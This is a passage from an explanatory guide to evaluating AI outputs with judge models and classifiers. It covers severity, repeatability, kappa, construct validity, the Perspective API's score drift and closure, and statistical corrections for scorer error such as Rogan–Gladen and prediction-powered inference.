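The longer scale broke many ties, but in about a quarter of the ties it broke, it ranked the worse item higher. The judges were all open models, now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

Dividing the ratings by 4 to get a score introduces another error. The ratings 0 to 4 are ordinal, so their order is meaningful but the distances between them may not be. The division treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, although in the shop's rubric the first separates a costly mistake from a harmless one and the second concerns a detail. Treating these steps as equal can reverse a trend. Suppose all answers get a 2 in one week, and in the next week half get a 4 and half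 get a 1. The mean score rises from 0.50 to 0.625. If the shop decides that the five ratings are worth 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.95 and 1, the mean falls from 0.70 to 0.55. The direction of the trend is certain only if the share of answers at or above each rating has moved the same way or not changed, so the shop should chart those shares along with the mean.

Judges also differ greatly in severity (how harshly they rate overall). On the essays, scored out of 1,000 points, Sunkavalli's most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 points below them. Swapping one for the other would move the mean by 0.219 on a scale from 0 to 1. By comparison, on a set of English essays each rated by two trained people, the two raters' averages differed by only about 1% of the scale. All 12 of Sunkavalli's judges still had similar correlations with the human scores, between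 0.47 and 0.56, because correlation ignores a constant offset. An operator who picks a judge by correlation alone therefore doesn't know what a score of 0.80 means, and needs some human ratings to correct the offset.

The wording of the prompt also affects a judge's ratings, by an amount that is hard to predict. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) replaced a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction, and one judge's agreement with the correct ratings fell by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points. Changing how randomly that judge picked its words moved agreement by at most 0.6 points. The prompt's effect differed for other combinations of judge and rated model, and on hard questions the one-sentence instruction sometimes raised agreement. Even a paraphrase that preserves a rubric's meaning can change which judges are more severe. When Sunkavalli reworded his rubrics and ranked 11 judges by severity again,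 about 3 of the 55 pairs of judges changed order in Portuguese and about 12 in English.

Length and style can influence a judge even when the prompt tells it to ignore them. The shop can measure the effect of length by adding 50 harmless words to each of 200 old answers and rating them again. If the mean rises by 0.02, and a later update makes the assistant's answers 100 words longer, the dashboard could show a gain of about 0.04 even if the answers are no better.

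Judges may also favour text from their own model family. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models could recognize their own writing and tended to prefer it. The choice of family matters, though not always through favouritism. In *Litmus* (2026), Gupta, Gupta and colleagues had two judges score the same 58 scientific answers with the same automatically written rubric. The scores' correlation with the correct labels was −0.06 when the judge was a Claude model and 0.75 when it was GPT-5.5. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of riddles from many cultures, two judges both accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. They were most lenient with the strongest models, perhaps because those models' wrong answers are more convincing. If so, upgrading the assistant can change a judge's error rate, just as it can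 change a guard model's.

### Repeatability and agreement with people

Repeatability is how often a judge gives the same text the same rating. Part of the variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced GPT-4o-mini's rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. The paper attributes the remaining changes to small numerical differences in how the provider's servers process each request.

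How consistently a judge model repeats its ratings depends strongly on the task. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that a judge gave identical marks to 91–97% of curriculum questions across five runs, even with some randomness. But when the judge marked 60 essay scripts six times at temperature 0, no script got the same total every time, and some totals varied by up to 15 marks out of 100. Verdicts on yes/no checks also vary. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one language model repeated its verdict on 71 of 82 answer-criterion pairs. The study also tested a specialized model that outputs a probability, whose verdicts on the main set of answers changed only when that probability was within 0.1 of 0.5.

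Average scores are much steadier than individual scores. *ListQA* (2026) rescored 9,045 answers from each of three models five times. Between 10% and 14% of the answers got different scores in different runs, but no model's mean moved by more than 0.0017. Such noise still matters when models' scores are close. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, rated 200 items per task ten times and found that the uncertainty was about as large as typical gaps between neighbouring models in its ranking.

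A judge can repeat itself perfectly and still be wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore rates every answer three times and reports the judge's self-consistency separately from its agreement with people. Sunkavalli's data show how little repeated calls can help. He split the variance of the essay scores into parts:

| Source of variance | Points² |
|---|---|
| Overall severity of the judge | 4,048 |
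| Judge's reaction to particular essay prompts | 245 |
| Judge's reaction to particular essays | 3,471 |
| Variation between repeated calls | 1,877 |

These add up to 9,641, so one call to a randomly chosen judge typically gives a score about 98 points from the panel's average for that essay. Averaging ten calls to the same judge divides only the last part by ten, which reduces the distance to 89 points, and further calls would not reduce it below 88.

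### Cohen's kappa

Studies of judges often report the share of items on which the judge and a person agree. This share can be high for a bad reason. Suppose a member of staff and the judge each check 100 of the shop's answers for policy errors:

| | Judge: fine | Judge: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: fine | 89 | 6 | 95 |
| Person: wrong | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

The judge model and the person agreed on 90 of the 100 answers, but the judge flagged only one of the five errors the person found. A judge that rated every answer as fine would have agreed with the person on 95.

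Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater gave out labels at their usual rates without looking at the answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. In the example,

p_e = 0.95 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 0.07 = 0.887,

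so κ = (0.90 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.12. If both raters had called half the answers wrong, p_e would be 0.50, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. For ratings from 0 to 4, researchers often use a weighted version that penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 4 against a 0 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 3.

A weakness of kappa is that it depends on the base rate. The earlier scorer, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, has a kappa against the truth of 0.36 if 2% of answers are wrong and 0.75 if half are. A judge with a kappa of 0.75 on a balanced test set may therefore look much worse on live traffic without having changed, so the shop should report sensitivity and specificity too.

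On well-defined questions, judge models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people checked whether answers broke specific rules. They agreed with the judge 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, within 0.05 of their kappa with one another. In *CulturalRiddles*, two people had a kappa of 0.80 on whether an answer was correct, and individual judge models had kappas between 0.79 and 0.81 with them.

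A judge model's ratings can differ widely from people's when the criteria are subjective. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that a judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.575 with the average of three people's for how well an image matched its target, but only 0.156 for a task that included rating how funny an acronym was. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), human raters had a kappa of 0.17 with one another on 90 items, while models had about 0.6 among themselves. A team that compared only models would have concluded that the ratings were fairly reliable, but the models may have shared a reading of the rubric that people didn't.

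### When more than one rating is right

People disagree partly because they make mistakes, but sometimes one person can see two ratings as correct. The answer about the sale coat, for example, left out the sale rule, which earns a 2 under the rubric. But it also told a customer how to return a coat that the shop won't accept, which is wrong and could cost the customer the postage, so a rater could just as reasonably give it a 0. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.

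Forcing people to choose one rating hides it. Suppose the shop asks staff whether the answer is misleading, and 60% say yes. That result fits two very different situations:

| What raters believe | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Only "yes" is right | 60% | 20% |
| Only "no" is right | 40% | 0% |
| Both are reasonable | 0% | 80% |
| Say "yes" when forced to choose | 60% | 60% |

In situation B, all raters accept "yes", compared with 60% in situation A, and those who also accept "no" pick between the two by coin toss. This difference matters if the shop wants to catch every answer that someone could reasonably call misleading, but no amount of forced-choice data will reveal it. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the raters' full views can be recovered from such data only if raters have instructions for what to do when several ratings fit.

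The judge also has to choose a rating in these cases, and it may choose differently from people. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 models, judges selected for their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected using ratings that allowed several answers. In an early version of the study, the best of eight judges on one toxicity task ranked second to last when judged by agreement with forced-choice ratings.

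The shop can fix this fairly easily. It can let staff tick every rating they consider reasonable, then decide itself how to treat the doubtful cases. It can also add a rule to the rubric: "If an omission makes the answer false for this customer, give 0." That rule resolves the coat example, but a rubric can't cover every case in advance. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes words with several meanings, which a better definition can fix, from words whose meaning is clear but whose boundaries are fuzzy. "Could change what the customer does" is fuzzy in this way, so a judge that must output one number will apply a cutoff that the number doesn't show.

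### Choosing the criteria

Someone has to decide what to rate. Teams often skip this step. A 2024 survey of language-generation research, which *Litmus* cites, found that 76.9% of the metrics came with no rationale. Litmus is a tool from the consulting firm PwC that proposes metrics by reading an application's source code. It first maps the application's components and how data flows between them. It then asks the people who run the application about anything it can't determine from the code, such as whether "insufficient evidence" should count as a success or a failure. The answer decides whether a rise in such replies should set off an alarm. Finally, the tool critically reviews each metric it has drafted. For one scientific question-answering system, it rejected 11 of 77 drafts, including a measure of search quality assigned to a component that only reads PDF files.

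Gupta and colleagues tested Litmus on three applications. On the scientific one, which had independent labels, its scores correlated with answer quality at 0.72, against 0.47 for the best competitor. On the other two, a language model had made the labels, and the margins were within the uncertainty. Litmus also covered more of the failures on the researchers' own checklists, but when they limited it to the same number of metrics as its main competitor, it kept its lead on only one application. Nobody has tested whether it chooses better metrics than a person would. Asking whether an event is good or bad before charting it seems sensible with or without the tool.

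A judge rates only what its rubric covers, so a missing criterion can hide a serious problem. Suppose 3% of conversations start to include a request for the customer's full card number, which the assistant never needs. The shop's rubric covers accuracy, resolution and tone, so 300 conversations a day could have this problem and still score 1. The shop can add an open question to the prompt, such as "Is anything else wrong with this conversation?", but the judge will report only the problems it recognizes. Staff should also read some conversations without a rubric. Reading a random 50 a week would give them a 78% chance of seeing at least one request for a card number, or a 22% chance if only 0.5% of conversations contained one.

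## Whether a score measures what it names, tested on the Perspective API

Suppose the shop adds a criterion about card numbers to its rubric and calls the total "helpfulness". The total might not measure helpfulness, even if the judge applies every criterion correctly. An assistant that explains the returns policy perfectly but never helps anyone start a return might score 0.95 while customers find it useless. Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures the property it is named after. Social scientists have worked on construct validity for decades because they also measure things that can't be observed directly, such as democracy or ideology.

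### From a concept to a number

In *Measurement Validity* (2001), the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier divided measurement into four levels. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted the scheme to generative AI. At the shop, the levels might look like this:

| Level | At the shop |
|---|---|
| Background concept: everything people might mean by the word | Helpfulness: solving the problem, saving time, being kind, telling the truth |
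| Systematized concept, or construct: an explicit definition | The answer gives every returns rule that applies to this customer, all correctly |
| Instrument: whatever produces the number | The judge model with its prompt, the rubric and the current policy |
| Measurement | 0.50 for the answer about the sale coat |

A score can go wrong when someone narrows the concept to a definition, or when someone turns that definition into an instrument. If staff object that a helpful answer should also start the return, they disagree with the definition, and a better judge model won't resolve that. If they find that the judge model fails to detect missing rules, the instrument is at fault. According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from the concept to the instrument, which makes it hard to tell what they are measuring. Writing the definition down also lets more people take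 part, because the shop's customer-service staff can say what a helpful answer contains even if they know nothing about judge models.

Since there is no observable true value of helpfulness to compare scores with, the case for validity has to rest on several kinds of evidence. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe seven, and the shop could check each of them:

| Kind of validity | Question | A check at the shop |
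|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | Read 20 answers with high scores and 20 with low ones |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole property and nothing else? | Compare the rubric with the full returns policy |
| Convergent | Does it agree with validated measures of the same property? | Compare the scores with those of trained staff |
| Discriminant | Does it stay distinct from measures of other properties? | See whether the scores mostly follow answer length |
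| Predictive | Does it predict related outcomes? | See whether low scores precede reopened tickets |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what people already know about the property? | See whether scores fall when the help page is out of date |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | See whether developers start padding answers with irrelevant rules |

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses the same framework to examine judge models.

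Jacobs and Wallach warn that convergent evidence can give a false sense of security if nobody has properly validated the measure used for comparison. Two judge models might agree, for example, because they share a bias. Evidence also doesn't transfer automatically to a new use, so a rubric that works for returns needs fresh checks before the shop applies it to warranty claims.

These checks take work, and Wallach and colleagues admit there is no definitive answer to how much validity is enough. They suggest demanding more evidence when more depends on the result. A shop that only wants to know which help page to rewrite could reasonably stop after a few checks.

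### Repeatable, calibrated and still wrong

A score can be repeatable without being valid, as when a judge model repeats its own mistakes. Poor repeatability is still a warning sign when the property being measured should be stable. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next under a model meant to measure teachers' effectiveness.

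Calibration doesn't guarantee validity either, because it compares scores with labels, and the labels may measure the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach describe models that US healthcare providers used to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Many predicted patients' future costs, on the assumption that people with greater needs cost more. But Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with similar needs, partly because they had less access to care, so even a model that predicted costs perfectly could underestimate their needs. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected for extra care were Black.

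### What Perspective meant by toxicity

The Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Since 2017 it has given texts a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for narrower attributes such as threats and insults. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a position paper by Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), surveyed 241 papers that used or studied the Perspective API. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion, 29 to filter training data, and 83 as a baseline for other classifiers. The remaining 18 were critiques. The paper concludes that the API was never fit for the central role it came to play.

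The first objection is to the definition. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, and a study of Twitter in which toxic conversations grew larger and deeper than others. An insult can drive its target out of a discussion while attracting onlookers, so this evidence doesn't refute the definition. But it does show that the effect depends on the reader, whereas the tool scores toxicity as a property of the text.

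The people who labelled the training data also used a broader definition of toxicity than the published one. The published definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but the labelling instructions required only one of the two. Suppose that out of 1,000 comments, 80 are rude, 60 are likely to make people leave and 40 are both. Only those 40 are toxic under the published definition, but 100 are toxic under the labelling instructions (80 + 60 − 40). A classifier perfectly calibrated to the labels would give a toxicity rate of 10%, when the rate under the published definition is 4%. These numbers are illustrative, and the real gap may be much smaller.

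### What the score left out

Perspective scores each text without its context. "I'm going to destroy you tonight" gets the same score whether a friend sends it before a game of chess or a stranger sends it. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which the tool flagged people arguing against hate speech and missed hate that readers need background knowledge to recognize. Most classifiers of the period had the same limitation.

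The tool also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, about 85 English words. Hartmann and colleagues attribute this finding to a 2023 paper by Talas and Hutchings and note that the published documentation omitted the limit. If a customer explained a problem politely for 90 words and then threatened the staff, the threat wouldn't affect the score.

Jigsaw normalized the scores against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean a 90% chance of toxicity on a forum where toxic comments are rare. The shop's abuse classifier had the same base-rate problem. A score of 0.9 also doesn't mean that a comment is more severe than one scoring 0.6. Many researchers nevertheless turned the scores into yes-or-no labels at thresholds such as 0.7, often without reporting the threshold.

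Some errors were specific to certain groups or languages. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. This is a failure of discriminant validity, because the score responded to the mention of an identity. A later study found that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Jigsaw didn't document who had labelled the data, so outsiders who measured these gaps couldn't trace their causes.

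### Using toxicity to measure political incivility

Researchers often used the toxicity score to measure concepts such as hate speech or political incivility, which overlap with toxicity but aren't the same. Hate speech targets people for characteristics such as religion or race, while a toxic comment can simply be rude.

In 2025, Gervais and colleagues tested Perspective as a measure of incivility on tweets by members of the US Congress. Hartmann and colleagues report that its best F1 at any threshold was 0.33, measured against people's judgements of which tweets were uncivil. For example, the F1 would be 0.33 if the tool missed half the uncivil tweets (50% sensitivity) and three out of four of its flags were wrong (25% precision).

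F1 depends on the base rate, though. If a share p of the tweets is uncivil, flagging every tweet gives

F1 = 2p / (1 + p),

which is 0.33 when p is 20% and 0.10 when p is 5%. So the result is no better than flagging everything if a fifth of the tweets were uncivil, but it shows a weak signal if only a twentieth were. Either way, choosing a better threshold can't rescue the measure, because 0.33 was already the maximum.

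Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, had already compared Perspective's scores with human ratings of American news and judged toxicity models inadequate for analysing incivility in news.

Hartmann and colleagues also criticize a 2023 paper on rising incivility among American politicians on Twitter for using the toxicity score without acknowledging the mismatch. The reported rise may still be real, because a poor measure can track a trend if its errors stay the same over time, but someone has to check that they do. If politicians had begun swearing more in friendly tweets, toxicity scores could have risen without any rise in incivility.

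### The same prompts, scored twice

Perspective's errors changed over time because Jigsaw kept retraining the model. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset researchers use to test whether language models write toxic text. The dataset contains about 100,000 sentences from the web, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Its creators scored the texts with Perspective before September 2020. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts in February 2023 and counted a prompt as toxic if it scored above 0.5.

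| | Before September 2020 | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Mean score of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Mean score of continuations | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Whole sentences scoring 0.75 or more | 25,000 | 5,228 |
| Whole sentences scoring below 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |

The number of toxic prompts fell by 46% (the paper gives 49%, which doesn't match its own counts). About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went from non-toxic to toxic.

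The fall came from a change in the scorer, because the text was identical on both dates. If a chatbot had produced exactly these prompts in both years, its dashboard would have shown toxicity falling from 22% to 12%, and its operator might have announced a large improvement in safety. The same change could also have hidden a real problem. If the share of prompts that the newer version flags had doubled, the dashboard would have shown 24%, close to the original 22%.

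Many of the largest score changes look like corrections, so the experiment doesn't show that the older scores were better. "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. A prompt containing strong profanity rose from 0.11 to 0.89. But these are among the most extreme changes, and without human labels for the other prompts, it's impossible to tell how many of the 10,000 reversals were improvements. Retraining may well have made the tool more valid while making its old and new scores incomparable.

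### Rankings and claims of progress

Pozzobon and colleagues found the same problem in HELM, a public benchmark that compares language models. HELM scored each model's answers when the model was added, so its ranking mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. In April 2023, the researchers rescored the stored answers of all 37 models. HELM's main toxicity measure is the share of answers that Perspective classifies as toxic. That share changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank.

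A model that moves up pushes others down, so more ranks than values can change. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd when its value fell from 0.107 to 0.090, while OpenAI's text-davinci-002 kept its value of 0.101 but dropped three places. Many of the value changes were tiny and the least toxic models hardly moved, so the old ranking still had some use. Still, these changes appeared when HELM had been running for only about six months.

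Old scores can also distort claims about new methods. The paper introducing UDDIA, a technique for making models less toxic, compared its results with baseline scores from an earlier paper. Rescoring only months after publication lowered UDDIA's result from 33.2% to 23.6% on a measure of how toxic a model's worst answers are. The baselines fell too, and UDDIA looked worse relative to them than before. Anyone who compared fresh scores for a new method with UDDIA's published 33.2% could have mistaken the effect of Jigsaw's retraining for an improvement from the new method.

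Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain Perspective, since slurs and coded language keep changing. But it gave users no way to keep using an older version. It posted some updates in an online group, where it warned that it couldn't announce them all. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend recording the date of every score and rescoring a fixed set of texts, much like an anchor set, whenever a benchmark adds models.

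Rescoring everything with one version makes the scores comparable, but doesn't help if the models it scores share its errors. Some developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data and then to evaluate the resulting models. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless sentences in African-American English, a bias that Hartmann and colleagues cite from earlier research, filtering removes many of those sentences. The model then learns less about the dialect and rarely writes in it, so Perspective gives it a low toxicity score and the filtering appears to have worked.

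### The case for Perspective

Perspective was free, and Jigsaw granted larger quotas on request. It responded in about 100 milliseconds, covered 18 languages and required no preparation of the text. Without it, a research group with a million comments and little money would often have had to study a much smaller sample.

Jigsaw also disclosed more than most commercial providers, including documentation of its models and some guidance on thresholds. Jigsaw's *Research* describes public datasets, academic papers, open-source code and a competition based on about 2 million comments. Jigsaw itself published the "I am a gay man" failure. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this openness made Perspective's faults unusually easy to document, and that closed competitors may have been worse.

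Perspective outperformed academic models in some realistic tests of hate speech detection, but it still did poorly in absolute terms. The tests therefore support choosing it over those models, but not trusting its scores as a measure of hate speech. It was better suited to sorting comments for human moderators. A newspaper that can check only 500 comments a day benefits from seeing the most likely offenders first, even if the scores are poor estimates of probability. A researcher who reports that toxicity rose by 10% needs a much stronger guarantee that the scores measure toxicity.

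### The closure and a possible successor

In July 2026, Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* still gave December 31, 2026 as the Perspective API's last day of service. It says that AI has advanced and that demand for a standalone tool like this has fallen. Jigsaw won't help users migrate. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread on a forum software company's support site, users are already discussing general language models as a replacement.

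After the closure, nobody will be able to score new texts with Perspective or check published scores by rescoring the texts. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore released scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. A developer can run a new classifier on the same snippets and compare its scores with Perspective's. The release contains only identifiers and scores, to avoid redistributing the texts. Users must get the texts from the original datasets, and some may no longer be available. The release also can't recover the versions of Perspective that Jigsaw replaced years ago.

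The researchers propose ten requirements for a successor:

| Requirement | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give every version a label that researchers can cite, and record which one produced each result |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops being suitable |
| Context | Take into account who is speaking, to whom, and what came before |
| Uncertainty | Make the score reflect how far people agree |
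| Languages | Test and report each language separately |
| Independence | Keep the tool open-source and separate from the systems it evaluates |
| Transparency | Open the model, training data and labelling instructions to outside audit |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with affected communities and preserve their disagreements |
| Accountability | Audit continuously and publish the findings and fixes |
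| Sustainability | Spread funding so that no single funder can end the service |

Some of these requirements conflict with privacy. Scoring a comment in context means collecting information about the speaker, the target and their conversation. Publishing details about the people who label data could expose them. Funding is another obstacle, and Hartmann and colleagues don't estimate what their proposal would cost. They also haven't built or tested a tool that meets these requirements.

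They found no existing classifier that satisfies both the first and second requirements. Detoxify, a popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's datasets and so inherited Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Some guard models let the operator define the property in the prompt, which makes it easier to match the score to that property. But as with a judge model, rewording the prompt can shift every score, so an operator who switches from Perspective to such a guard should save the exact prompt and model version with each score.

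## Estimating a rate when the scorer makes mistakes

A scorer can follow a sound definition and still misjudge individual texts, and its mistakes rarely cancel out in the total. The shop's scorer for wrong policy information has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, so it flagged 6.5% of conversations when only 2% contained wrong information. If the shop knows both rates, it can calculate the 2% from the 6.5%.

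### From the true rate to the measured rate

Let θ be the true rate, p the share of items the scorer flags, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Some flags are correct and the rest are false, so

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ).

Collecting the terms in θ gives a straight line:

p = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × θ.

The line starts at the false positive rate, 1 − Sp, because a scorer with imperfect specificity flags some items even when none has the property. Its slope is Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J, which equals 1 for a perfect scorer.

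Take a judge model with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the values that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, used in their simulations. Its line is p = 0.3 + 0.6θ:

| True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 42% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 66% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 100% | 90% |

When the true rate is 50%, the measured rate is 60%. If the true rate rises 10 points to 60%, the measured rate rises only 6 points to 66%. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%. At 75%, the number of false flags equals the number of missed items, so a team that checked the dashboard then would wrongly conclude that the judge was unbiased.

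The flatter slope also makes alarms less sensitive. With this judge, a monitor that alerts only when the measured rate changes by more than 5 points would miss true changes of up to 8.3 points.

### Working backwards

Solving the equation for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also make mistakes. For the judge whose measured rate is 60%, the formula gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 50%. For the shop's scorer, it gives (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 2%.

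The formula can also return impossible values. If the shop's scorer flagged only 4% of conversations one day, the corrected rate would be −1.3%, because a scorer with 95% specificity should wrongly flag about 5% of conversations even on a day with no true cases. A single negative value may be chance, and analysts usually report it as 0. Repeated negative values suggest that the specificity is higher than the shop thinks.

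The same idea works for ratings with several levels. The operator replaces the two error rates with a matrix giving the probability of each judge rating for each true rating, then inverts the matrix. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 items on a six-point scale with a judge that avoided the extremes. The judge put 312 items in the fourth category, where 250 belonged, and the correction reduced this to 265. However, the correction needs enough human labels in every category, and these are hard to get when some ratings are rare.

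### What the correction costs

The shop doesn't know the exact sensitivity and specificity, so it has to estimate them from conversations that people have labelled. Suppose staff label m₁ conversations that have the property and m₀ that don't, and the scorer then rates n new ones. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

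The three terms in the numerator come from uncertainty in the measured rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. For the judge with a measured rate of 60%, using 1,000 new conversations and 100 labelled ones of each kind, they add up to 0.00024 + 0.000525 + 0.000225 = 0.00099. Dividing by 0.6² gives a variance of 0.00275, or a standard error of 5.2 points. The corrected rate is 50%, give or take 10 points, compared with a raw rate of 60%, give or take 3.

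The raw rate looks more precise than the corrected rate, but its interval usually misses the true rate. Lee and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with these settings at each of 21 true rates. At all but a few of those rates, the raw 95% intervals almost never contained the true rate. The corrected intervals, which include a small adjustment for limited labels, contained it about 95% of the time.

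Scoring 10,000 conversations instead of 1,000 only reduces the margin from 10 points to 9, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

The division by J² makes weak scorers very expensive. The table keeps the true rate at 50%, with 1,000 new conversations and 100 labels of each kind:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Sum | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 5 points |
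| 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 10 points |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 18 points |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 37 points |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 76 points |

The last interval covers every possible rate. When the sum is exactly 1, the scorer is equally likely to flag a good item or a bad one, so the number of flags gives no information about the true rate and the formula divides by zero.

Correcting the rate can make the estimate worse when the scorer is weak. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6 and the true rate is 40%, the raw rate is 48%, an error of 8 points. The corrected rate has no large systematic error, but its standard error is 19 points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that epidemiologists have known about this trade-off since at least 2003.

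A change in the rate is easier to estimate than its level. If the shop uses the same calibration labels for two weeks, an error in the estimated specificity shifts both corrected rates in the same direction. When the two rates are fairly close, the shifts are similar in size and mostly cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other. Suppose the judge flags 60% of 10,000 conversations one week and 66% of 10,000 the next. The corrected rise is 10 points, give or take 3, while each week's level is uncertain by about 9 points. This works only if the judge's error rates were the same in both weeks.

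The labels can be split unevenly between the two kinds of conversation. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten of each kind to see which error rate is worse, then allocating the rest to make the interval as short as possible. For a rare property, almost all the labels should go to items that don't have it. At the shop, where 2% of conversations are wrong, the variance formula gives a split of about 27 good conversations to each bad one.

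### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a different approach in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. It measures the scorer's average error directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity:

1. The judge scores 10,000 of the week's conversations and flags 60%.
2. The shop draws another 200 at random from the same week. Staff label them, and the judge scores them too.
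3. Staff find that 100 of the 200 are wrong. The judge flags 120, so its average is 10 points too high.
4. The shop subtracts those 10 points from 60% and gets 50%.

As a formula, with Ŷ for the judge's score and Y for the human label,

θ̂ = (mean of Ŷ on the 10,000) − (mean of Ŷ − Y on the 200).

The correction also works for scores that aren't yes-or-no. If the judge's mean quality rating is 0.82 and its ratings on the labelled sample average 0.05 higher than staff ratings, the corrected mean is 0.77.

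Subtracting the whole average error isn't always best, because a poor judge adds noise of its own. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and makes a partial adjustment:

θ̂ = (mean of Y on the 200) + λ × (mean of Ŷ on the 10,000 − mean of Ŷ on the 200).

Suppose staff find that 52% of the sample is wrong, and the judge flags 63% of the sample but only 60% of the other conversations. The sample probably contains too many bad conversations by chance. With λ = 0.61, the estimate becomes 52 + 0.61 × (60 − 63) = 50.2%. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the labels, so a useless judge gets a λ near 0 and has little effect on the estimate.

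The next table compares the methods in two cases, each with 10,000 scored conversations in addition to the labelled ones. The first case uses the judge above (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7), and the second uses the shop's scorer (sensitivity 0.8, specificity 0.95). The labelled conversations are a random sample, and the margins come from the variance formulas.

| Method | True rate 50%, 200 labels | True rate 2%, 1,260 labels |
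|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.9 points | 0.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 9.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 6.1 points | 1.3 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 5.5 points | 0.7 points |

In both cases, the shop would do better to use the human labels alone than the Rogan–Gladen formula. For the rare property, the labels alone also beat the original form of prediction-powered inference. PPI++ does best, but the gain is modest. In the first case, it is as precise as 316 human labels would be, so the 10,000 judge scores add about as much precision as 116 more labels.

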